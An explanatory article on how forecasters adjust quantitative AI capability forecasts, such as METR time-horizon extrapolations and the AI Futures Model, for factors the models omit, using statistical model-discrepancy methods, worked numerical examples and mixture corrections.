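# Correcting AI capability forecasts for unmodelled factors using expert judgement

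## What capability forecasts leave out

An AI capability forecast estimates when AI systems will be able to do a particular kind of work, such as all the programming at a leading AI company. Some forecasters rely on surveys or intuition. Others build a quantitative model, a set of equations that turns measured trends into a probability distribution over dates. These models omit processes that their builders know or suspect matter, such as a shortage of training data or government action to slow the industry. Many forecasters therefore use their judgement to adjust the model's dates before stating their own forecasts.

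The *model output* is the distribution that the model produces from its equations and parameters. An *unmodelled factor* is a process that affects the outcome but has no term of its own in the model. A *correction* is the change a forecaster makes to the model output to account for unmodelled factors. The *all-things-considered forecast* is what the forecaster believes after making the correction.

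*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, sorts forecasting methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, compute-centric models, and extrapolation of measured trends. Only compute-centric models and extrapolation yield a model output in the sense above. Modest changes to a compute-centric model's parameters can move its forecast dates by decades, and extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

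### How a model arrives at a date

A forecaster first needs a measure of capability that has a history. Recent forecasts lean heavily on the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and then AI agents (language models with tools for acting on a computer) attempted the same set. The longer a task takes a person, the less often an agent completes it. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

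$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success and $t$ is the human working time. The values of $h$ and the steepness $\beta$ come from the fit. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 0.8, and for the models in the study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Both horizons measure how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

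The simplest way to relate the measure to time is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025, rising from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. A causal model uses the factors that drive progress instead of the date. These are usually measured as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a laboratory uses ten times as much training compute, and its methods now need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

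A research note by Thomas Kwa, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is small enough to show how the parts of a causal model connect. In it, compute $C$ grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and efficiency $S$ starts out growing fivefold a year, so effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year. The share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do follows from it:

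$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log (C S) - \log E)\big)$$

$E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how readily more capability leads to more automation. People work only on the tasks that remain, so a staff of size $L$ amounts to $L/(1-f)$ on each. As $f$ rises, research output increases, so $S$ grows faster and raises $f$ further.

To get a date from a capability trend, a forecaster must first decide how much capability is enough. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress, uses a milestone called the Superhuman Coder. A company with this AI could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, has since adopted a weaker milestone, the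 Automated Coder, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). This is an AI that can replace a leading laboratory's whole coding staff. With the AI running on 5% of the compute and no human coders, work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. To place the milestone on the trend, the forecasters guess which time horizon corresponds to it, then work out the effective compute at which systems would reach that horizon.

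The parameters are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each one a range. In April 2025 Lifland put the doubling time of the horizon between 2.5 and 9 months, and the horizon that a Superhuman Coder needs between one month and 1,200 years of working time (both are 80% intervals). Each run of the simulation draws a value for every parameter and returns a date. Repeating this thousands of times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a distribution of dates. For Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model, with Lifland's ranges, the median was August 2027 and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. That interval is wide, but it leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty about any process that has no parameter in the simulation.

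### A plain extrapolation

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, concedes that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". Suppose the best system has an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. To reach one working month, or 167 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of about 54, which is 5.75 doublings ($\log_2 54 \approx 5.75$). At one doubling every four months, which fits recent models better than the seven-month average, this takes 23 months.

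Small changes to the assumed pace or the target change the answer a good deal. The table adds the older pace, a variant in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a second target of ten working years (20,000 hours). The second target was Lifland's median estimate, in April 2025, of the time horizon a Superhuman Coder would need on tasks like METR's.

| Growth of the 80% horizon from 3.1 hours | Months to 167 hours | Months to 20,000 hours |
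|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 23 | 51 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 40 | 89 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 18 | 29 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecast reaches the nearer target five months sooner and the farther one 22 months sooner. The total time for all the doublings approaches 40 months as their number grows, so the forecast horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

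The 23-month figure depends on which tasks are used to measure the time horizon. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, the values shifted, though most stayed within the old confidence intervals. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so more than three of the 5.75 doublings lie where nobody can yet check the trend. The forecast assumes that compute, research staff and data keep growing as they have, that AI speeds up AI research no more than it already did during the period the trend is based on, and that each doubling is as hard as the last. It also assumes that 80% success on month-long test tasks corresponds to some ability that matters outside the test, and that nothing interrupts the industry in the meantime.

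Kwa and colleagues did a similar calculation for the 50% horizon. Their central estimate was that it would reach one working month in mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. They warned that the interval didn't account for future changes in the trend or for the difference between their tasks and real ones, and that these were the source of most of their uncertainty. Such an interval measures how precisely past data determine the trend line, so a reader who takes it for the forecasters' full uncertainty will be far too confident.

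### Five kinds of omission

A forecasting model can leave out a relevant process, use a curve of the wrong shape, ignore the difference between performance on tests and performance at work, exclude an event by assumption, or contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Forecasters can know more about some of these problems than about others.

The AI Futures Project models AI that speeds up software research, but not AI that designs better chips, builds them faster or enlarges the economy that pays for them. Its forecasters expect these effects to take longer than software gains, but think a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. Leaving them out therefore makes the modelled takeoff, the period from automated coding to AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, too slow. The model also in effect assumes that data improves as fast as algorithms,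 and Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would make the forecast dates slightly later. Each process added to a model brings parameters that someone has to guess. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and limited its own model to eight, partly to make it easier to understand and less sensitive to assumptions.

A model can contain every relevant process and still have the wrong functional form. The main example is whether the time horizon grows exponentially or faster. METR found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. But Lifland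 and Jurkovic noted that METR scores an agent on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so the horizon stays finite as long as success falls with task length, though it might become enormous. METR reports that the data up to March 2025 fit an exponential much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is some evidence against a sharp upward bend before then, but it doesn't rule out a gentle bend or one that starts later, and the Automated Coder milestone lies in the later part of the curve.

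The gap between benchmarks and real work is easier to study. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. Much paid work has none of these features. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, and that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code base's own maintainers to fix the same problems. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon may correspond to only a few minutes of an experienced employee's work. But performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. If that continues, the gap would delay milestones but not slow the trend. Because the original tasks all came from software or research, METR followed up with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found similar exponential trends in other domains,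 at different absolute levels.

Forecasters can also account for this gap within the model. Lifland thought that a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, and raised the figure to ten years for METR's tasks. This 20-fold increase adds 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at four months per doubling. In their second model, Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimated how long AI would take to master large code bases, to work without ready-made feedback, and so on. They also included an item for "unknown unknowns", which Lifland put at 5.5 months and two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch put at 14.7. A forecaster who later corrects for a factor the model already includes counts it twice.

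Some events are missing because the forecast assumes they won't happen. The dates in Lifland and Jurkovic's models hold only if there is no pandemic, nuclear war or comparable catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that these assumptions fail. If the model gives a 50% conditional chance of a milestone by some year, and the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a government intervention that would cut this to 10%, the unconditional chance is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 42%.

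Forecasts also leave out errors that nobody has found yet. The simulation behind the AI 2027 forecast was supposed to raise the speed of research gradually as AI improved, from 1.1 times the unaided pace in the worked example to 8.5 times at the milestone. Because of an error in the interpolation formula, the program used a value of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87, which made the median date for a Superhuman Coder about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic added a note on the bug in December 2025, eight months after publication. Measurements can contain such errors too. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting behind its time horizons. Forecasters cannot list undiscovered errors in advance. They can only judge how likely such errors are, based on how thoroughly people have tested the model and how earlier models of its kind turned out.

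### Whose forecast it is

Because a model leaves out these factors, the people who build it need not believe its output. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is unusually explicit about this with its model GATE, which simulates how investment in AI leads to automation, higher output and further investment. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), describes how the model combines a compute-based account of AI development, a framework for automation, and a model of economic growth. Anyone can change the settings on a public website and see how the predicted dates change. Epoch AI states in the documentation that these predictions are not the institute's own forecasts. They depend on the chosen equations and parameter values, and they assume that AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying the broad dynamics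 of automation and calls its quantitative predictions much less reliable.

The disclaimer matters because people quote model outputs without their conditions. In a survey of other models, the AI Futures Project notes that GATE's median parameters give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Someone who quotes 2034 as the date Epoch expects has mistaken a model output for an all-things-considered forecast. The AI Futures Project publishes both for its own model, and in December 2025 Lifland's two medians were about a year and a half apart. That difference shows readers the size of the correction, which they can't work out from GATE's output alone.

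## The gap between model and reality as an uncertain quantity

Lifland's correction of about a year and a half expresses a belief about how far his model is from reality. Engineers and climate scientists have the same difficulty with their simulations, and statisticians have a standard way of writing it down. It goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), who illustrated their method with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. The usual practice had been to adjust a simulation's parameters until it matched the observations as well as it could, and then to predict with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the remaining mismatch as an unknown quantity with its own probability distribution. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the equation in its simplest form:

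$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th observation, made under conditions $x_i$. The model's prediction is $\eta(x_i,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The model discrepancy $\delta(x_i)$ is the difference between reality and that prediction at the best parameter values, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. (The original equation also multiplies $\eta$ by an unknown constant.) The discrepancy is systematic, so repeating a measurement under the same conditions gives the same $\delta(x_i)$ with a new random measurement error.

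For a straight-line trend in the logarithm of the time horizon, the equation becomes

$$\log_2 h_i = (a + b\,t_i) + \delta(t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $t_i$ is the release date of system $i$ and $h_i$ its measured horizon. The parameters are the line's starting level $a$ and its slope $b$, in doublings per year. The discrepancy $\delta(t)$ is the number of doublings by which the real trend is above or below the line at date $t$. If a shortage of training data has halved the horizon by 2029 compared with the line, $\delta(2029)$ is $-1$. The error $\varepsilon_i$ arises because METR tests each system on a limited set of tasks.

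*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) separates uncertainty about a model's inputs from uncertainty about its structure, including whether the science is wrong or incomplete and whether the code has bugs. A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs $a$ and $b$ but keeps the discrepancy $\delta$ at zero in every run. Omitting the discrepancy therefore amounts to being certain that the model has the right structure at every future date.

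### Why past data cannot separate the two

Suppose the horizon has grown by exactly three doublings a year for several years. This could be because $b$ is 3 and the model omits nothing, or because $b$ is 2.5 and a process outside the model, such as a burst of spending on a new training method, has added half a doubling a year. Both explanations give the same sum of line and discrepancy at every past date, so measurements of past horizons can't distinguish them. But their forecasts differ if the burst ends now. The horizon will grow by six doublings over the next two years under the first explanation and by five under the second, so the two forecasts will differ by a factor of two.

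Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. O'Hagan argues that for any parameter values $\theta$, if $\delta$ is defined as reality minus the model's prediction at those values, the model plus discrepancy matches reality perfectly. With unlimited observations, a researcher would learn the true curve within the range of the data, but $\theta$ could still be anything. How much of the past the researcher credits to the line rather than the discrepancy depends on their prior beliefs. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) points out that these beliefs can continue to influence the parameter estimates however much data anyone collects.

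Forecasters who fit the line without a discrepancy term still make this choice, usually without noticing. The fit credits the slope with whatever part of the omitted process rises or falls steadily over time. With many observations, the fitted slope approaches

$$\hat b = b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t, \delta(t))}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

In the example, the burst of spending adds 0.5 a year, so the fit gives 3.0 for $b$ even if the true value is 2.5. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including a discrepancy term to keep such structural errors out of the parameter estimates.

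The harm from a biased parameter estimate depends on what the parameter represents. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which have no true value beyond whatever makes the model fit, from physical parameters, which describe something real. The slope of a plain trend line is close to a tuning parameter. A causal model has physical parameters, such as how much algorithms improve when research effort doubles. If an omitted process has biased that estimate, the model will mispredict what happens when research effort changes, which is what the forecaster built it to predict.

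### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem in an example so simple that they knew the right answer. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The model is a straight line, $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. In reality the machine loses some work to friction, and loses proportionally more as the effort increases:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

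The losses vanish at very low effort, so the true efficiency is 0.65. Can someone who fits the straight line to noisy observations recover that number?

O'Hagan's slides give the results without a discrepancy term. Each entry below is the estimate of $\beta$, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
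| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value lies three standard deviations above the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91, so the extra data make the analyst more confident in a wrong number. The one estimate close to 0.65 is due to the small sample, and more data from the same range move it back towards 0.605. The best-fitting value also depends on where the observations lie, so a line fitted in one range is wrong in another. With a slope of 0.565, the model predicts 0.85 units of work at an effort of 1.5, where the machine does 0.91. At an effort of 6 it predicts 3.4 against a true 3.0, and at 20 it predicts 11.3 against 6.5.

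The researchers then added a discrepancy term with a vague prior. They used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, with a mean of zero, so that before any data the real machine was as likely to do better than the line as worse. The estimate of $\beta$ became much less certain and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more observations, but predictions outside it didn't improve. All the observations lay below an effort of 4. The prediction at 6 was still acceptable, but predictions for higher efforts were worse. Far from the data, a zero-mean discrepancy adds no information, so the forecast reverts to the fitted line with a wide interval, which O'Hagan warns may still be too narrow.

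Finally, they gave the discrepancy an informed prior, which required $\delta$ and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could write down these conditions without taking a measurement, because they express only that a machine has friction and that friction matters more as the machine works harder. Of the three analyses, only this one recovered the true efficiency.

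Knowing the true efficiency is not enough to extrapolate well. At an effort of 6, the straight line with the correct slope of 0.65 predicts 3.9, which is further from the real 3.0 than the prediction with the biased slope. To predict well, the analyst also has to know how friction behaves at efforts nobody has tried. O'Hagan calls this requirement "seriously challenging". *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) likewise ranks extrapolation as much harder than estimating parameters or predicting within the data, and warns that results may be unreliable without good prior information.

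O'Hagan's second example is closer to forecasting a date. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools, and the analyst wants to know when it will be hottest. The true peak comes 2.24 time units after the start. The model correctly includes a rise followed by a fall, but wrongly assumes exponential cooling. With 91 observations from the first time unit, the estimated peak time was 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47. With observations up to time 2, just before the real peak, the estimate was 3.61, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. The estimate came close, at 2.52, only once the observations extended well past the peak. An AI forecaster fitting a model to the years before a milestone is like the analyst with only the early measurements.

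This is the formal case for expert judgement. A forecaster needs $\delta$ at future dates but can learn little about it from past observations of AI capability without assuming how the past discrepancy will continue. The missing information has to come from what someone knows about stocks of training data, chip factories or the plans of AI companies. The forecaster must therefore supply a prior for the discrepancy, though this argument doesn't show that anyone's prior is accurate. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan could choose a good prior because friction is well understood and they had written the true curve themselves.

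Some statisticians would rather rely less on judgement. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, object that informed priors lack theoretical guarantees. They split the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter values and a part caused by wrong parameter values. They prove that the data can identify the parameters if the analyst fixes in advance the average size of the first part, at least over some region of the data. Zero is the default, but for an experiment with falling balls they chose a positive constant because they knew that air resistance mattered. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, develop the method further and report accurate predictions for the mirrors used in chip-making, at temperatures far above those in their data. A little outside knowledge can therefore improve predictions considerably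 when a model's parameters have physical meaning. For the time horizon, a forecaster would have to name a period in which the model's average error at its true parameter values is known, and choosing that period also requires judgement.

### Counting a factor twice

A process missing from a model's equations can still affect the data forecasters use to fit the model. The fitted trend then already includes the process's past influence, so a correction should add only the difference between its future and past influence. Adding the whole effect would count part of it twice.

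AI assistance with AI research is the clearest case. Suppose the time horizon is growing by 3.0 doublings a year, at a time when AI assistance makes research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. The forecaster expects the speed-up to reach 1.5. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.5 gives 4.5 doublings a year, but this treats the observed 3.0 as the pace of unaided researchers. Their pace would be $3.0/1.1$, or about 2.7, so the forecast should be

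$$3.0 \times \frac{1.5}{1.1} \approx 4.1 \text{ doublings a year}$$

Over the 5.75 doublings to a horizon of one working month, the mistake shortens the forecast from 16.9 months to 15.3. If the speed-up had been growing while the data accumulated, the right divisor would be the average speed-up over that period.

The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to the speed of research, but AI help with software doesn't speed up the construction of data centres. At the initial growth rates in METR's small model, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If AI speeds up only that share, and the horizon follows effective compute, the pace rises to about 3.7 doublings a year instead of 4.1. This assumption changes the answer as much as the double counting did, so a forecaster has to decide which part of the trend a factor affects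 and how much of that factor's effect the trend already includes.

The AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its own model and reported it in August 2026, among minor changes to the code. The model converts growth in effective compute into growth in measures such as the time horizon. To calibrate the conversion, the forecasters compared the observed growth rate of the time horizon with the current growth rate of effective compute. They had taken the latter from a simulation in which only humans do the research, because it was easier to compute. This made little difference while AI contributed almost nothing, but the group now thinks that AI assistance has a noticeable effect.

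Suppose effective compute would grow by one power of ten a year with human researchers alone, but actually grows by 1.1 powers of ten because AI helps. If the horizon grows by 3.0 doublings a year, each power of ten corresponds to 2.7 doublings. The old calibration would have divided by 1.0 instead of 1.1 and got 3.0. The forecasters then applied this inflated conversion to a simulated future that did include AI assistance. When effective compute in that future grows by 1.5 powers of ten a year, the model gives 4.5 doublings a year instead of 4.1. The error made the model predict the Automated Coder too early, and it would have grown as AI assistance grew. The group now calibrates against the growth rate with AI assistance included.

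Factors that slow progress can also be in the trend already. In the same update, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, considered whether AI's reasoning habits and trustworthiness ("epistemics and alignment") might delay the Automated Coder. He remarked that the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, should already reflect such problems, since they have been reducing uplift all along. A forecaster who delays the milestone because engineers have to check unreliable code would be counting the checking time twice, since the measured uplift already includes its effect.

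Halstead then gave a reason why the trend might include too little of it. Technical skill and trustworthiness may be complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. For example, an engineer's typical hour of work might consist of 50 minutes of writing code, which AI can speed up, and 10 minutes of checking, which it can't. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the hour's work takes 35 minutes and uplift is 1.7. If AI writes ten times as fast, the work takes 15 minutes and uplift is 4. However fast the writing becomes, uplift never exceeds 6. Early measurements of uplift already reflect the time spent checking. But checking's share of the remaining time rises from less than a third to two thirds between these two cases, and an exponential fitted to the early measurements would eventually predict uplift above 6. A correction for such a bottleneck is justified to the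 extent that the bottleneck will hold progress back more than it did while the trend formed.

### Factors that shift a forecast and factors that widen it

Once a forecaster has removed what the trend already contains, the remaining discrepancy at a future date needs a probability distribution. If its mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\tau$, and the model output has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then, provided the two are independent, the corrected forecast has

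$$\text{mean} = m + \mu, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}$$

When a forecaster knows which way a factor pushes, $\mu$ differs from zero and the forecast shifts. Automated hardware research is an example, since it could hardly make takeoff slower. When the direction is unknown, $\mu$ is zero and the factor only widens the forecast. The vague prior for the machine had this effect, while the informed prior, which ruled out a machine that gains work from friction, produced a shift. Most factors both shift and widen the forecast. Lifland, for example, guesses that data will delay progress slightly but allows that it could be less of a bottleneck than his model assumes, so his view implies a small shift and a larger widening.

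When omitted factors push a forecast in opposite directions, their expected effects can cancel, but each factor still adds uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts six more doublings in two years, with a standard deviation of 1.5, but omits two independent processes. The forecaster expects one to add half a doubling and the other to remove half a doubling, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean stays at six, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.1. A forecaster who leaves the model's output unchanged because the two omissions offset each other will be overconfident.

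An event that may not happen, such as government action to slow the industry, affects one side of the distribution. If it has a 20% chance of occurring and would reduce progress by two doublings, it lowers the mean by 0.4 doublings. The median may hardly move, because in four cases out of five nothing changes. Most of the effect is a longer tail of slow outcomes, which adjusting only the median date would not capture.

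Whether a factor shifts a forecast or widens it also depends on whether the forecast is expressed as a pace or a date. At three doublings a year, 5.75 doublings take 23 months. If an omitted process is equally likely to change the pace to two or four doublings a year, the average pace stays at three, but the time becomes either 34.5 or 17.25 months, which average about 26. A slowdown delays the date by more than an equal speedup brings it forward. A forecaster who is unsure of the direction should therefore widen the distribution of the pace and calculate the dates from it, because equal margins on both sides of the date would leave out too much of the late tail.

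## Ways to apply a correction to a model's output

Forecasters with one or two reasons to distrust a finished simulation usually change its output directly instead of writing down a full distribution for the discrepancy. They can do this in at least seven ways, which reflect different beliefs and can produce very different tails.

Suppose a forecaster runs a model at the start of 2027 and gets ten equally likely dates for the Automated Coder, each at the start of a year: 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2036, 2039, 2044 and 2057. The waiting times $T_i$ are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 17 and 30 years. If we define a percentile as the first date by which the cumulative probability reaches that percentage, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 2029, 2033 and 2044. Percentiles jump from one date to the next with only ten runs, but would move smoothly in a real simulation with thousands.

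### Moving or stretching the dates

The simplest correction adds the same number of years $c$ to every run:

$$T_i' = T_i + c$$

With $c = 2$, the whole distribution moves two years later and keeps its width. This is right if every possible future contains the same delay, for example because every route to the milestone needs a chip factory that will open two years late. Few omitted factors delay every future equally. A shortage of training data that begins in 2031, for instance, can't delay a milestone that arrives in 2029. Shifting dates earlier can also produce impossible results, since a shift of three years would put the first run in 2026, before the forecast. A shift also gives the discrepancy a mean but a standard deviation of zero, so the forecaster claims to know exactly how much the model's omissions matter.

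A forecaster who thinks the model has the right median but is overconfident can stretch the distribution instead. Stretching the calendar dates doesn't work well. If the forecaster doubles every run's distance from the 2033 median, the earliest run lands in 2025. Stretching the ratios of waiting times avoids this:

$$T_i' = m\left(\frac{T_i}{m}\right)^{k}$$

Here $m$ is the median waiting time, six years, and $k$ is the stretching factor. With $k = 1.5$, a two-year wait becomes 1.2 years and a 17-year wait becomes 28.6 years.

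Forecasters can check the factor $k$ against their beliefs about how much uncertainty the model omits. If the logarithm of the waiting time is roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, and the omitted factors add independent uncertainty with standard deviation $\tau$, then $k = \sqrt{1 + \tau^2/s^2}$. A factor of 1.5 therefore implies that $\tau$ is about 1.1 times $s$, so the omitted factors add more uncertainty than everything in the model combined.

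Stretching also makes very early dates more likely. In the example, it gives a 10% chance of arrival by early 2028. A forecaster whose only doubts are about obstacles has no reason to raise the chance of early arrival, and should stretch only the dates after the median.

### Changing a parameter to imitate the missing process

A forecaster can also keep the model's equations and change a parameter so that it stands in for the missing process. If $M$ is the function that turns a run's parameters $\theta_i$ into a waiting time, the corrected run is

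$$T_i' = M(\theta_i + \Delta)$$

Suppose the time horizon grows at a constant pace in each run. To represent a data shortage, the forecaster cuts every pace by a third, which multiplies every waiting time by 1.5. This assumes that the shortage acts on progress just as a slower pace would, in every run and from the first day. If the shortage starts only in 2031, the three runs that arrive by then should stay where they are, and the others should slow down only from that point:

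$$T_i' = 4 + 1.5\,(T_i - 4) \quad \text{for } T_i > 4$$

The median is then 2034 instead of 2036.

The advantage of changing a parameter is that the model calculates the consequences. In a model where AI speeds up AI research, a slower start also means less help from AI later, an effect that shifting the dates would miss. But such a model can turn a small error in the substitute value into a large error in the date. Another problem is that once a parameter called "pace" includes a guess about data, its value no longer matches any measurement of the pace, and a colleague who later replaces it with a better measurement will delete the correction without noticing.

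### Mixing in a fallback

These corrections all start from the model's own runs. If the model is badly wrong, the runs may be a poor guide to reality even after adjustment. The forecaster can allow for this by mixing the model output with a fallback distribution, which describes what to expect if the model is no good:

$$P(T \le t) = w\,P_{\text{model}}(T \le t) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{fallback}}(T \le t)$$

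The weight $w$ is the probability that the model is adequate. The argument for this operation comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were concerned with estimates of catastrophic risk. A calculation gives only $p_{\text{sound}}$, the probability of an event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let $r$ be the chance that the argument is sound, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ the probability of the event if it isn't. The probability of the event itself is then

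$$r\,p_{\text{sound}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

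Ord and colleagues point out that the adjustment matters most for extreme probabilities. With such a small chance of error, a moderate probability might move only from 10% to 10.001%. AI forecasters usually trust their models much less than that, so their moderate probabilities move noticeably too. If the ten runs have a weight of 80% and the fallback consists of ten equally likely dates (2032, 2037, 2042, 2047, 2057, 2067, 2077, 2087, 2107 and 2127), the chance of arrival by 2034 falls from 60% to 50%, and the chance of arrival after 2057 rises from zero to 10%. Whatever probability the model gives for arrival after 2057, the combined probability cannot be lower than the fallback's weight times the fallback's probability, here $0.2 \times 0.5$.

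To choose $w$, a forecaster can consider three possible sources of error that Ord and colleagues distinguish: the background theory, the model built from it and the calculation. If the forecaster is 95% sure of the theory, 90% sure that the model applies it adequately and 95% sure that the code is right, $w$ is $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95$, or about 81%. "Adequately" here means accurately enough for the question, since every model is incorrect in some respect.

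Two historical cases involve unmodelled factors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected reactions involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They understood the physics but had modelled too little of it. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out heating by radioactive decay, which nobody knew about at the time.

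A mixture can still miss the truth if its fallback is too narrow. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so in Kelvin's case the fallback would have had to extend to more than a hundred times his estimate to include the true age. The fallback has to describe what the forecaster would believe on learning that the model had failed. If it is built on the same assumptions as the model, it is likely to fail too.

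### Weighting several models or anchors

When a forecaster has several models, the mixture extends naturally:

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(T \le t), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Each weight expresses how much the forecaster trusts that model. The components can also be versions of one model with different anchors, the measurements that determine how much capability the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project has combined three such versions since August 2026, anchored to the time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue.

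Suppose a second model gives waiting times of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 years. Weighting the two models equally gives a combined median of 2032, between the first model's 2033 and the second's 2030. The forecaster has to average the probabilities rather than the dates. If one model gives 2030 a 100% chance and the other gives 2040 a 100% chance, averaging the dates gives 2035, which has no chance under either model. Averaging the probabilities gives 2030 and 2040 a 50% chance each.

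Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument makes a hidden error in the first less dangerous if the two arguments are independent. Suppose two models each have a 20% chance of being inadequate. If their failures are independent, there is a 4% chance that both fail. If instead there is a 10% chance of a shared error that ruins both, and the rest of each model's risk is independent, the chance that both fail is about 11%. The AI Futures Project's anchors feed into the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake in that projection would throw off the dates from all three. Similar dates from the three anchors are therefore weaker evidence than similar dates from three separate models.

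### Reweighting the simulated futures

A forecaster may have a firm view about one probability but accept the rest of the model. In the ten runs, the chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2032 is 40%. If the forecaster believes it is 20% after considering obstacles the model omits, they can keep the date in each run and change only how probable each run is.

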